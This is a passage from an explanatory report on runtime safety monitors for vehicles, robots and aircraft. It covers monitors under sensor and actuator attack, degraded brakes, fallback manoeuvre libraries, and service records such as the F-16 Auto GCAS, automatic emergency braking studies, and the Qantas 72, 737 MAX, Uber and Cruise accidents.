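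All of this applies only to systems that settle by themselves. In an unstable system, such as a rod balanced on its end, small errors grow, and an attacker can make the estimate wrong by any amount without being detected. Stafström and colleagues therefore call for a local controller that stabilises such a system first. That controller presumably needs at least some readings that the attacker cannot alter.

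### Does the guarantee fail all at once?

Al-Eryani argues that an attack on a monitor's inputs changes its failure "from a rate into a discontinuity". That is, safety would be guaranteed up to some number of false readings and not beyond it, rather than declining gradually as more readings become false.

The argument rests on an exact condition for monitors that intervene only after the system has actually left its permitted region. Without noise, such a monitor can guarantee safety against *q* false readings if and only if removing any 2*q* readings still leaves enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity. (The "only if" part assumes that the controller can steer the system into the states that the false readings hide.) This condition is less demanding than requiring the remaining readings to determine the full state. In the six-cell network with two trusted counters, the monitor could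 tolerate one false reading if the safety limit applied to every cell, two if it applied to a single cell, and three if it applied only to the total load.

Below this threshold, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical readings, so neither more computing power nor a better detector would help. Al-Eryani ran the same simulated attack against monitors that handled the ambiguity differently. Overload begins at 1:

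| What the monitor does | Fallback takes over | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one possible state, chosen by the attacker | Never | 52.9 |
| Fits a single estimate to all the readings | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Intervenes as soon as the readings are ambiguous | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Considers every possible state | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Considers every possible state, but from a few steps ago | Step 18 | 18.5 |

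The monitor that considered every possible state kept the network safe, and Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor always does so if the number of false readings and the noise stay within their assumed limits and the fallback works. The sudden loss therefore need not compromise safety, but the monitor may now intervene when the system is safe, because it has to act whenever one of the possible states is dangerous.

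The change is also less sudden if the attacker's powers are limited. When Al-Eryani capped how far each phone-derived reading could be shifted, the uncertainty grew roughly in proportion to the cap, and the monitor could tolerate shifts of up to about 0.13. An attacker with an imperfect model of the network also risked being detected. The attack was detectable in 92 per cent of simulated cases when the model error was 1 per cent, and in 76 per cent when it was 0.5 per cent. These are again failure rates, but they depend on what the attacker knows rather than on how reliable the sensors are.

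The guarantee still vanishes at once in one case, when an attacker controls more sensors than the designers allowed for. In the earlier example of three distance sensors, a monitor designed for one false reading recovers the exact distance if one sensor is false. If two are false and both report 12 metres, it accepts 12 and discards the only correct reading. The sensors' ordinary failure rates don't show how likely this is, so designers have to work out which sensors an attacker could reach together, for instance because they share a device or a network connection. The sensors within reach can change over time, and Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who can switch between sensors defeats some systems that would survive an attack on a fixed set.

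Even a monitor that stays safe gives the attacker some control. Al-Eryani found that an attacker who can push the system close enough to its limit can force the fallback to take over at any time. This would make a delivery robot in a corridor stop unnecessarily, but if the target is a car on a motorway, forcing it to stop could be the purpose of the attack.

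## What if the actuators fail or the fallback is not safe?

A monitor with accurate sensors still depends on the brakes. The machine in the earlier examples needed 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. It travelled 5 metres during the half-second delay and another 10 while braking at 5 metres per second squared. If worn brake pads or a wet floor halve that deceleration, braking takes 20 metres and the whole stop takes 25. A monitor still set for 15 metres commands braking 10 metres too late, and the machine hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

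| Deceleration the brakes deliver | Distance needed from 10 m/s | Result if the monitor acts at 15 m | Highest speed at which 15 m is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 15 m | Stops just in time | 10 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 17.5 m | Hits at 4.5 m/s | 9.1 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 25 m | Hits at 7.1 m/s | 7.5 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 55 m | Hits at 8.9 m/s | 5 m/s |

If the brakes lose just a fifth of their strength, the vehicle collides at 4.5 metres per second, because a braking vehicle loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

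### The commands a guarantee takes for granted

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the available commands, which Hobbs and colleagues fix in advance from the actuators' limits. They warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model. If the brakes weaken, for example, fewer states are recoverable, but a monitor that receives no information about the change will keep enforcing the old boundary.

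*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) calculates how much actuator strength a safe set requires. For each point on the set's boundary, it finds the smallest fraction of full strength that would keep the system from crossing. The largest of these fractions is the *invariance authority demand*, Γ. If Γ is at most 1, the actuators are strong enough.

If we ignore the delay, the recoverable set for the machine with brakes of 5 metres per second squared contains every state in which the distance is at least *v*²/10. On the boundary, the machine must brake fully, so Γ = 1 and any loss of braking strength breaks the guarantee. If the monitor instead keeps the machine within the smaller set in which the distance is at least *v*²/5, half braking is enough on the boundary. Γ is then 0.5, and the guarantee still holds if the brakes lose half their strength. But at 10 metres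 per second, the monitor has to act 20 metres from the obstacle, whereas 10 metres would be enough with brakes at full strength.

Safety filters use a function *h* to define the set of safe states. A large value of *h* doesn't show that the actuators have spare capacity. Lin and colleagues prove that one can rewrite *h* to take any positive value at a given state inside the set without changing the set.

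If Γ is above 1, engineers can strengthen the actuators by that factor or choose a smaller set. Retuning the filter does not help. Lin and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a corridor, with a filter that treated every position between the walls as safe at any speed. When no permitted commands remained, doubling the filter's tuning constant briefly restored some, but the vehicle still left the corridor. Full braking from the start also failed, because the vehicle had started in an unrecoverable state.

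### Noticing that an actuator is weak

A monitor can detect weak brakes by comparing the deceleration it commanded with the deceleration it observes. It must allow for the time that healthy brakes take to respond. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models car brakes with a time constant of 150 milliseconds, so they deliver about 63 per cent of the commanded deceleration after that time. This lag adds about 1.4 metres to a stop from 10 metres per second, unless the half-second delay already includes it.

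Once the braking force has built up, 0.2 seconds of full braking should reduce the speed by 1 metre per second. Brakes working at half strength reduce it by only 0.5, a difference that a speed sensor accurate to 0.1 metres per second can detect. But the machine covers nearly 2 metres during that measurement. If it began braking 15 metres from the obstacle, the monitor detects the fault too late for braking to prevent a collision.

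The monitor therefore has to test the brakes earlier, and a gentle test may not be enough. Brakes whose maximum has dropped to 2.5 metres per second squared will still carry out a command for 1 metre per second squared perfectly. Only a short burst of hard braking, somewhere with plenty of room, will reveal the drop.

A controller can also respond to a possible actuator failure before it has a firm diagnosis. *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) describes a vehicle whose ability to turn depends on friction. The controller assigns a probability to each possible level of friction and updates these probabilities by checking whether the vehicle starts to move. If a turn becomes too unlikely to work, the controller rules it out and stops the vehicle. It also plans with the worst-case braking distance. In 500 simulated runs on wood treated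 with talc, the vehicle completed 92.6 per cent safely, compared with 84 per cent when it used learned models without these precautions. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, since it allows up to a 4.6 per cent chance of exceeding the heading margin each time the vehicle brakes, or up to 46 per cent over ten braking events.

### Working with what is left

Once the monitor has a lower estimate of the braking strength, it can redraw the boundary. At 10 metres per second, the machine with halved brakes needs 25 metres to stop. If the nearest obstacle is 40 metres away, the monitor has time to slow the machine down. If it is 20 metres away, the fault has made the state unrecoverable, even though the distance and speed haven't changed.

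Designers therefore have to decide in advance which failures the machine must withstand. If its sensors detect obstacles at 15 metres, a vehicle that must stay safe after losing half its brakes can never drive faster than 7.5 metres per second, even when all its brakes work.

More actuators give a damaged machine more options. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) study a research car that can drive, brake and steer each of its four wheels separately. They distinguish a *degradation*, in which a part still works but less well, from a *failure*, in which it stops working. When either occurs, the car's controller lowers the limits on the affected wheel and redistributes the work.

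The damaged car will still be unable to perform some manoeuvres. To predict which ones, Reuter and colleagues ran 33,300 simulations on 222 segments of a real ring road, with various speeds, lane changes and faults. They recorded how far the car strayed from its planned path and trained a network to predict a range for that deviation. The car has 67.5 centimetres to spare on each side in a lane of average width, so the planner can reject manoeuvres whose predicted deviation is too large. They used simulations because a system that learns these limits on the road must first deviate dangerously.

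All of this depends on finding the fault quickly. A quadrotor that loses a rotor can no longer control which way it faces, but *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (2026) presents a controller that provably keeps it on its path using the other three rotors. The proof assumes that a reliable detector reports the failure and that the quadrotor switches to three-rotor control instantly. The quadrotor can tilt and drift while a real detector finds the failure, so a monitor would have to add that drift to its safety margin.

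### The evacuation that nobody could certify

The simplest way to avoid depending on a doubtful actuator is to choose a fallback that does not need it. The designers of Sterela's runway robot first planned an automatic evacuation, in which the robot would drive itself off the runway if a plane had to make an emergency landing. Masson explains that the analysts rejected this plan because they would have had to certify everything the evacuation depended on, including the navigation system, the battery, the sensors and the actuators. The robot couldn't measure its battery charge precisely, so it might have run out of power halfway.

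If the operator fetches the robot instead, a flat battery or a navigation error no longer makes the plan fail. The operator still needs a trustworthy position for the robot, and the robot still needs a working stop in case communication fails.

However, the stopped robot is still an obstacle on the runway, so stopping is acceptable only because the operator has time to reach the robot before the plane lands.

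### When stopping is unsafe

The protective stop in the robot-arm experiments locked the arm's joints, which is sensible when someone is walking towards the arm. If the arm is already pressing a person against a table, locked joints keep the person trapped, and the arm needs to back away. Releasing the joints could also free the person, or it could drop the arm and its load on them. To choose correctly, the monitor needs data on where the arm is touching the person as well as on the arm's position.

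An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the fallback can itself be dangerous. A helicopter whose engine has failed can descend by *autorotation*, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning, but a badly timed command during the descent can cause a crash.

When a self-driving car can no longer drive itself, regulations require a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which usually ends with the car stopped. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called minimal risk. A car that stops in a live motorway lane can still be hit by traffic approaching from behind at 30 metres per second.

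In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) consider a remote operator who may try to move the damaged, stopped car slowly to the hard shoulder, where it would usually be safer. But the connection could drop on the way, the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. The operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is and moving it when both risks are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin found that the rules they reviewed give no details on how to resolve this.

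They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself on a road where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road well when nothing is wrong. This seems right and follows from the definition of a recoverable state. If standing in a fast lane counts as a hazard, a state from which the car can only stop there is not recoverable. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude many motorway sections without a hard shoulder, so regulators would have to decide how much risk to accept from a short stop.

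*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from city streets. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pinned a pedestrian under a tyre. In another, in Austin in 2026, a self-driving car blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of one neighbourhood and could not clear the road. Traffic can usually get around one stationary car, but if a lost connection or a software fault triggers the same fallback in a whole fleet, the street is blocked. Designers therefore also have to check what happens when many vehicles stop together. The paper doesn't report how often such incidents happen, and it can't show how many collisions the same stopping rule prevented.

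### Manoeuvres prepared in advance

If the system cannot stop safely, the monitor can choose from a library of emergency manoeuvres, like the flight paths mentioned earlier. In *Emergency Maneuver Library*, Arora, Choudhury and colleagues built one for a full-size autonomous helicopter. Each manoeuvre ends in a hover, and engineers could extend it to end in a *loiter*, a holding pattern the helicopter repeats.

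One method selected a small library of manoeuvres from 500 candidates. At each step it added the manoeuvre that most increased the probability that at least one in the library would be free of obstacles. It provably achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible probability. In an example at 25 metres per second, adding more than about five manoeuvres brought little benefit.

During flight, the safety check works like simulating a single fallback, except that it searches the whole library for a manoeuvre that stays entirely within space the sensors have found clear. If it finds none, the helicopter carries out a manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

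The helicopter flew at up to 56 metres per second during four months of tests. At the permitted deceleration of 0.75 metres per second squared, stopping in a straight line from that speed takes about 2.1 kilometres. A level turn at the permitted bank angle of 25 degrees has a radius of about 690 metres. A library that includes a turn therefore lets the helicopter fly fast with much less clear space ahead, provided there is room to the side.

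The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, and it assumes that the helicopter can bank and slow down as calculated. A jammed control could invalidate every manoeuvre in the library. Engineers could prepare separate libraries for the most likely faults, but the monitor would have to identify the fault before choosing a library. A holding pattern also uses fuel, so it only postpones the landing.

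Wind can push an aircraft off a stored path. A *funnel library* therefore stores, for each manoeuvre, a region around the path that the aircraft should stay inside as long as disturbances stay within a limit. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) tested a library of 40 manoeuvres on a small aeroplane, which attempted each of 15 obstacle courses once and completed 14. These were ordinary flight manoeuvres, but a monitor could store its fallbacks the same way.

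A library can also contain manoeuvres that stop the vehicle in a better place. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022) includes one that moves a drone upwards before it stops. For cars, *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes planning an emergency path together with the normal one, so that the car has a way out before it begins a lane change. According to the survey, planning a new emergency path at every step takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary.

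### When someone falsifies the commands

An attacker can also change a command after it leaves the monitor, so that the motor accelerates when the monitor sends a brake command. This makes the system's state harder to estimate, because the monitor normally estimates it from its readings and the commands it has sent.

*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) shows that a monitor can recover the state of a linear system without noise, despite up to *r* falsified actuators and *s* falsified sensors, if and only if the system is (2*r*, 2*s*)-*sparse strongly observable*. This means that the sensor readings still determine the state when any 2*r* actuators receive unknown commands and any 2*s* sensors are removed.

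The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the sensor-only case. Two competing explanations of the readings may each assume *r* falsified actuators and *s* falsified sensors, so together they can involve 2*r* actuators and 2*s* sensors. With no falsified actuators, the condition becomes (0, 2*s*), which is the 2*s*-sparse observability described earlier.

The new condition can be much more demanding, as the vehicle at the wall shows. Suppose its sensors take readings at regular intervals and its acceleration stays constant in between. When the commands could be trusted, three distance sensors were enough to tolerate one false sensor. If the commands may be false, successive distances give only the average speed between readings. The motor could speed up and slow down in step with the readings and produce the same distances as steady driving. The vehicle therefore also needs three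 speed sensors, so that one of each kind remains when any two sensors are removed.

In this example, the monitor can recover the state even if the attacker controls the vehicle's only motor. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues point out that the limit of half for false sensors does not generally apply to actuators, since in some systems every actuator can be false. Once the monitor has the state, it can also identify the altered commands.

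But a monitor that knows the system's state may still be unable to return it to safety. If an attacker controls the only brake, for example, the monitor can't prevent a collision even if it predicts one exactly. Safety requires actuators that the attacker cannot reach and that are strong enough to overcome the ones it controls. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) contrasts this with ordinary fault-tolerant control, which uses the working actuators to make up for failed ones. Under attack, the working actuators must keep the system safe whatever the attacker makes the others do.

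Suppose the machine has a trusted brake that can slow it by 5 metres per second squared and a motor that can accelerate it by 2 metres per second squared. If the motor fails, the machine can stop from 10 metres per second within 15 metres. If an attacker runs the motor at full power throughout, the machine reaches 11 metres per second during the half-second delay before braking and then slows by only 3 metres per second squared, so it needs about 25.4 metres. A monitor that always allows for this attack has to brake about 10 metres earlier on every trip. In the 2022 simulations, adding an attack detector removed this kind of excess caution and improved performance even without an attack, though the margin then presumably has to cover the time the detector needs to detect an attack.

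## What does the record of monitors in service show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from calculations, simulations and short trials. A few monitors have also been in use for years on ordinary aircraft and cars, where nobody chose the hazards in advance. Their record is harder to interpret because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

### The F-16's ground-collision monitor

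The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has one of the clearest records of any monitor. The controller it monitors is a human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, Auto GCAS locates the aircraft by GPS. It simulates the path of a roll and pull-up, and starts that recovery when the path meets the stored terrain plus a safety buffer. This is its only manoeuvre, and the pull is always 5g. Engineers could verify a single fixed manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots recognise it from their training, though one calculated for each situation might be more efficient.

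The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Under the first, the recovery must not leave the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. Under the second, the pilot can switch the system off or choose a smaller safety buffer for low-level flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off.

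The 1.5-second criterion comes from 1995 tests in which the pilots also rated the timing of each recovery and their own anxiety, so it is based partly on what a competent pilot finds uncomfortable.

Auto GCAS stays inactive when a subsystem it needs has failed, because a recovery based on bad data could be worse than none. If it acted on data from a failed inertial navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Hardware and software tests check for such single failures.

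The 2016 rescue shows how late Auto GCAS acts. The student passed out while turning at nearly 9g, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor radioed three times for a recovery. Auto GCAS took over at about the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that average rate of descent, the aircraft would lose at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

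### Counting rescues

Before the system entered service, AFRL evaluated 103 flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and recorded no failures, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units. Testers set up these fly-ups, so they were not quite a fair sample of real emergencies. If they had been, the failure rate would very probably be below 0.2 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues give a reliability of 98 per cent, presumably because they also count times when the system was unavailable.

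By May 2016, the software was on more than 600 F-16s and the Air Force had counted four rescues. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL, later put the total at ten pilots and nine F-16s saved, in a post reproduced by Defence Blog. That count is some years old and the system was still in service in 2026, so the total may well be higher.

We can't be sure how many of these pilots would have died without the system. The 2016 case is unusually convincing because the pilot was unconscious, whereas a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The accident rate before the system entered service gives a rough check. There were 34 accidents in 13 years, or about 2.6 a year, and four rescues in roughly the first 20 months of service, or about 2.4 a year. The similarity suggests that most of the counted rescues prevented a crash, although the number of aircraft and the hours they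 flew changed between the two periods.

The number of ground collisions per flight hour with and without the system would be a better measure than a list of rescues, which leaves out the collisions that the system failed to prevent and any harm from needless fly-ups. A lack of rescues also does not mean that a monitor has failed. Asia Times reported that, in the summer of 2020, 92 per cent of the US Air Force's F-35As had software capable of running Auto GCAS and none had yet recorded a rescue. The system had been on that aircraft for only about a year, and there may have been no collisions to prevent.

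### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking provides much better data, because researchers can compare millions of cars that have it with millions that don't. The system detects a vehicle ahead, warns the driver and brakes if a collision is close.

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states, and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes. Cars with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49 per cent less often than cars without it.

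The difficulty is exposure, since cars that are driven more also crash more. The researchers therefore used crashes in which the car was struck from behind as a stand-in for how much it was on the road. If *S* is the number of cars that struck the vehicle in front and *C* the number struck from behind, the estimated reduction is

1 − (*S*/*C* with braking) ÷ (*S*/*C* without braking).

This assumes that emergency braking does not change how often a car is struck from behind. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested the assumption on a smaller group of small SUVs and pickup trucks whose mileage was known:

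| | With emergency braking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |
| Struck the vehicle in front | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Struck from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |

The raw counts give a reduction of 53 per cent by the formula and 58 per cent by mileage. But cars with the system tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less anyway. After adjusting for model year and a few other factors, the researchers got similar reductions from the two methods: 48 per cent by the formula and 50 per cent by mileage.

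They also found that cars with emergency braking were struck from behind about 6 per cent less often, so the formula slightly underestimates the benefit. Correcting for this would raise the estimate from 48 per cent to about 51, which would account for the small gap between the methods.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) broke the results down by the worst injury in the crash:

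| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | 2015–2017 models | 2021–2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

The improvement in newer models is statistically significant only for all crashes together. Of the three reductions, the one for serious crashes is the smallest, even though it includes crashes that braking made minor as well as those it prevented. This may be because serious crashes tend to happen at higher speeds, where the car needs much more distance to stop.

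Protection for pedestrians is far weaker. Systems designed to detect them reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent.

These figures measure the effect of buying a car with the system, which is not quite the effect of the monitor's braking. The carmakers' records show which cars left the factory with emergency braking but not whether it was switched on at the time of the crash, so the true effect of an active system could be larger. But every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, and some drivers will have braked themselves after hearing it. Cautious drivers may also be more likely to choose these cars. They would hit other cars less often but be struck from behind about as often as anyone else, which would make the brakes look more effective than they are. PARTS adjusts for driver age, alcohol, distraction and other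 factors, which should remove part of this error. The remaining error could not easily explain an effect of about half.

### Braking for nothing

Nobody has an equally good figure for false activations, because police reports record crashes but usually not a car braking hard on an empty road. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking. That is about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but most drivers probably never complain to a regulator, and some complaints may concern justified braking.

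In the mileage study, cars with the system were struck from behind 6 per cent less often, with a confidence interval of 1 to 10 per cent. This is some indirect evidence that needless braking was not causing many collisions, since it should have made such strikes more frequent. A more cautious calculation, which treated each vehicle separately, gave an interval from a 3 per cent increase to a 14 per cent reduction. A small increase therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely in these models.

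False activations have become part of an argument over regulation. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to put emergency braking on at least 95 per cent of their new US cars and light trucks. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that they have now done so. The promise was modest, because a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour.

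A federal rule issued in May 2024 is much stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. Stopping from 62 miles per hour takes about six times the distance needed from 25, so the system has to recognise danger much further away, where its readings are less certain and false alarms are hardest to avoid.

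Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, describe how litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration then left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. One reason, given in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Since the simpler systems already prevent about half of front-to-rear crashes, the dispute is mainly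 about the remaining half and about pedestrians.

### Qantas flight 72

Accident investigators can often reconstruct a function's actions to within a fraction of a second, a level of detail that fleet-wide statistics can't provide. But they investigate because something went wrong, so their reports contain little evidence of how often the same function worked.

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

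The aircraft's flight computers have protections that push the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes so high that the wing may lose lift. These protections resemble a safety monitor, though they are built into the flight controls. The computers received angle-of-attack data through three separate units, one of which had begun to send short bursts of wrong values.

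The designers had allowed for a faulty unit. The computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and compared each with the median of all three. If either differed too much from the median, they ignored the new data and kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single burst of wrong values. But if a second burst was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept the wrong value. On flight 72 they accepted an angle of about 50 degrees and commanded a sharp dive to escape a stall that did not exist.

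Comparing three sources was therefore not enough, because the rule for handling a disagreement worked only if bad data did not return at just that moment. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s in which this weakness had affected an aircraft's path. Ordinary flight testing would have been very unlikely to find it. Airbus then redesigned the rule.

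### The Boeing 737 MAX

Ten years later, wrong angle-of-attack readings contributed to two much worse accidents. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

The function involved, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), was a part of the flight controls that Boeing added so that the 737 MAX would handle acceptably at high angles of attack. It was not strictly a safety monitor, because it did not check the aircraft or the pilots' commands against an agreed set of safe states. But it could act on the controls without the pilots' request, so its failure is relevant to any monitor that can do the same.

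MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian aircraft the left sensor jumped to nearly 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. In both cases MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but a few seconds after they released it, MCAS could act again. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times.

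Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and respond correctly, but Indonesia's accident investigators found this mistaken. The same faulty sensor also set off other warnings, so the crew had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

In the version that the US aviation regulator approved in 2020, the software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also normally acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and the pilots always have enough control to override it. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but this is not necessary here because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The A330's designers had a harder problem because its protections were supposed to keep working after one unit failed.

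### The Uber crash in Tempe

Both aircraft functions acted when they should not have. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the fault was in the other direction. An Uber test car, driving itself at night with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
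|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 20 m/s | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 20 m/s | The classification kept changing, among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 s | 19 m/s | The software recognised an emergency but withheld emergency braking |
| 0.2 s | 18 m/s | An alarm sounded and the car began a gentle slowdown |
| 0 s | 17 m/s | Impact |

The sensors thus detected her in plenty of time. But the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It therefore could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

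Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid hard stops for false detections. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it would only sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

The car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Without the delay, braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 17 metres per second to about 8. She might have survived, but the software would have had to predict the collision earlier to avoid it.

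The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Afterwards, Uber dropped the one-second delay and arranged for Volvo's system to stay on.

The delay was meant to prevent needless hard stops, which were a real problem, and the investigation could not show how many it had prevented or whether any of those would have caused a crash. It is still hard to defend, because a designer who suppresses a monitor's action needs something else that will act in time, and a person who has watched a mostly reliable system for hours is a poor choice.

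### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Tandon and colleagues include this accident in their collection of failed stops.

According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA that November, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact but stay where it was after a frontal one. The rule assumed that the software would identify the type of impact correctly and that nobody was under the car. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that a camera on the taxi's left side had shown the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

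Moving out of traffic after a minor collision is usually sensible, but the system lacked a check that the road under and around the car was clear before it moved. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software to keep them stationary in such a case.

Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a wide range is understandable, because its taxis had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver, and one accident in that distance is statistically compatible with anything from one per million miles to one per 200 million. This calculation tends to overstate the accident rate, because nobody would have made it if the accident had not happened.

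## How much safety does a monitor add, and does the gain last when the controller changes?

Cruise could give only a rough estimate of how often its accident might recur, because failures that rare take a very long time to count. It is tempting to calculate a monitored system's failure rate from two rates that are easier to measure. Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 *demands*, meaning situations in which a mistake could cause harm, and its monitor misses one danger in 100. Multiplying the two gives

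1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

This is correct only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed than at any other time.

### Why the rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the controller and the monitor use the same distance sensor, and in one demand in 10,000 the sensor misses an obstacle, so neither detects it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The system now fails in about 11 demands per 100,000, ten because of the sensor and one because of separate failures. Cutting the monitor's own mistakes by 90% would reduce the total only to 10.1, and eliminating them would still leave 10, which is ten times the first estimate.

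Separate sensors and hardware remove many such faults, but the controller and monitor can still fail together because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, such as when a cyclist appears from behind a lorry. The controller fails in a tenth of the hard demands and never in the others, which is one failure in 1,000 overall. The monitor misses half of the dangers in hard demands and one in 200 in the rest, or about one in 100 overall. These are the same rates as before, but the system now fails in 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/2,000 of all demands, 50 times the rate calculated by multiplying the two overall rates.

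Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give the general formula in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. The probability that both components fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how strongly the demands that are difficult for one are also difficult for the other. In the cyclist example, the covariance is 0.00049, nearly all of the probability that both fail. Engineers rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it. Experiments have also shown that independently developed programs do not fail independently.

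### A monitor that may be perfect

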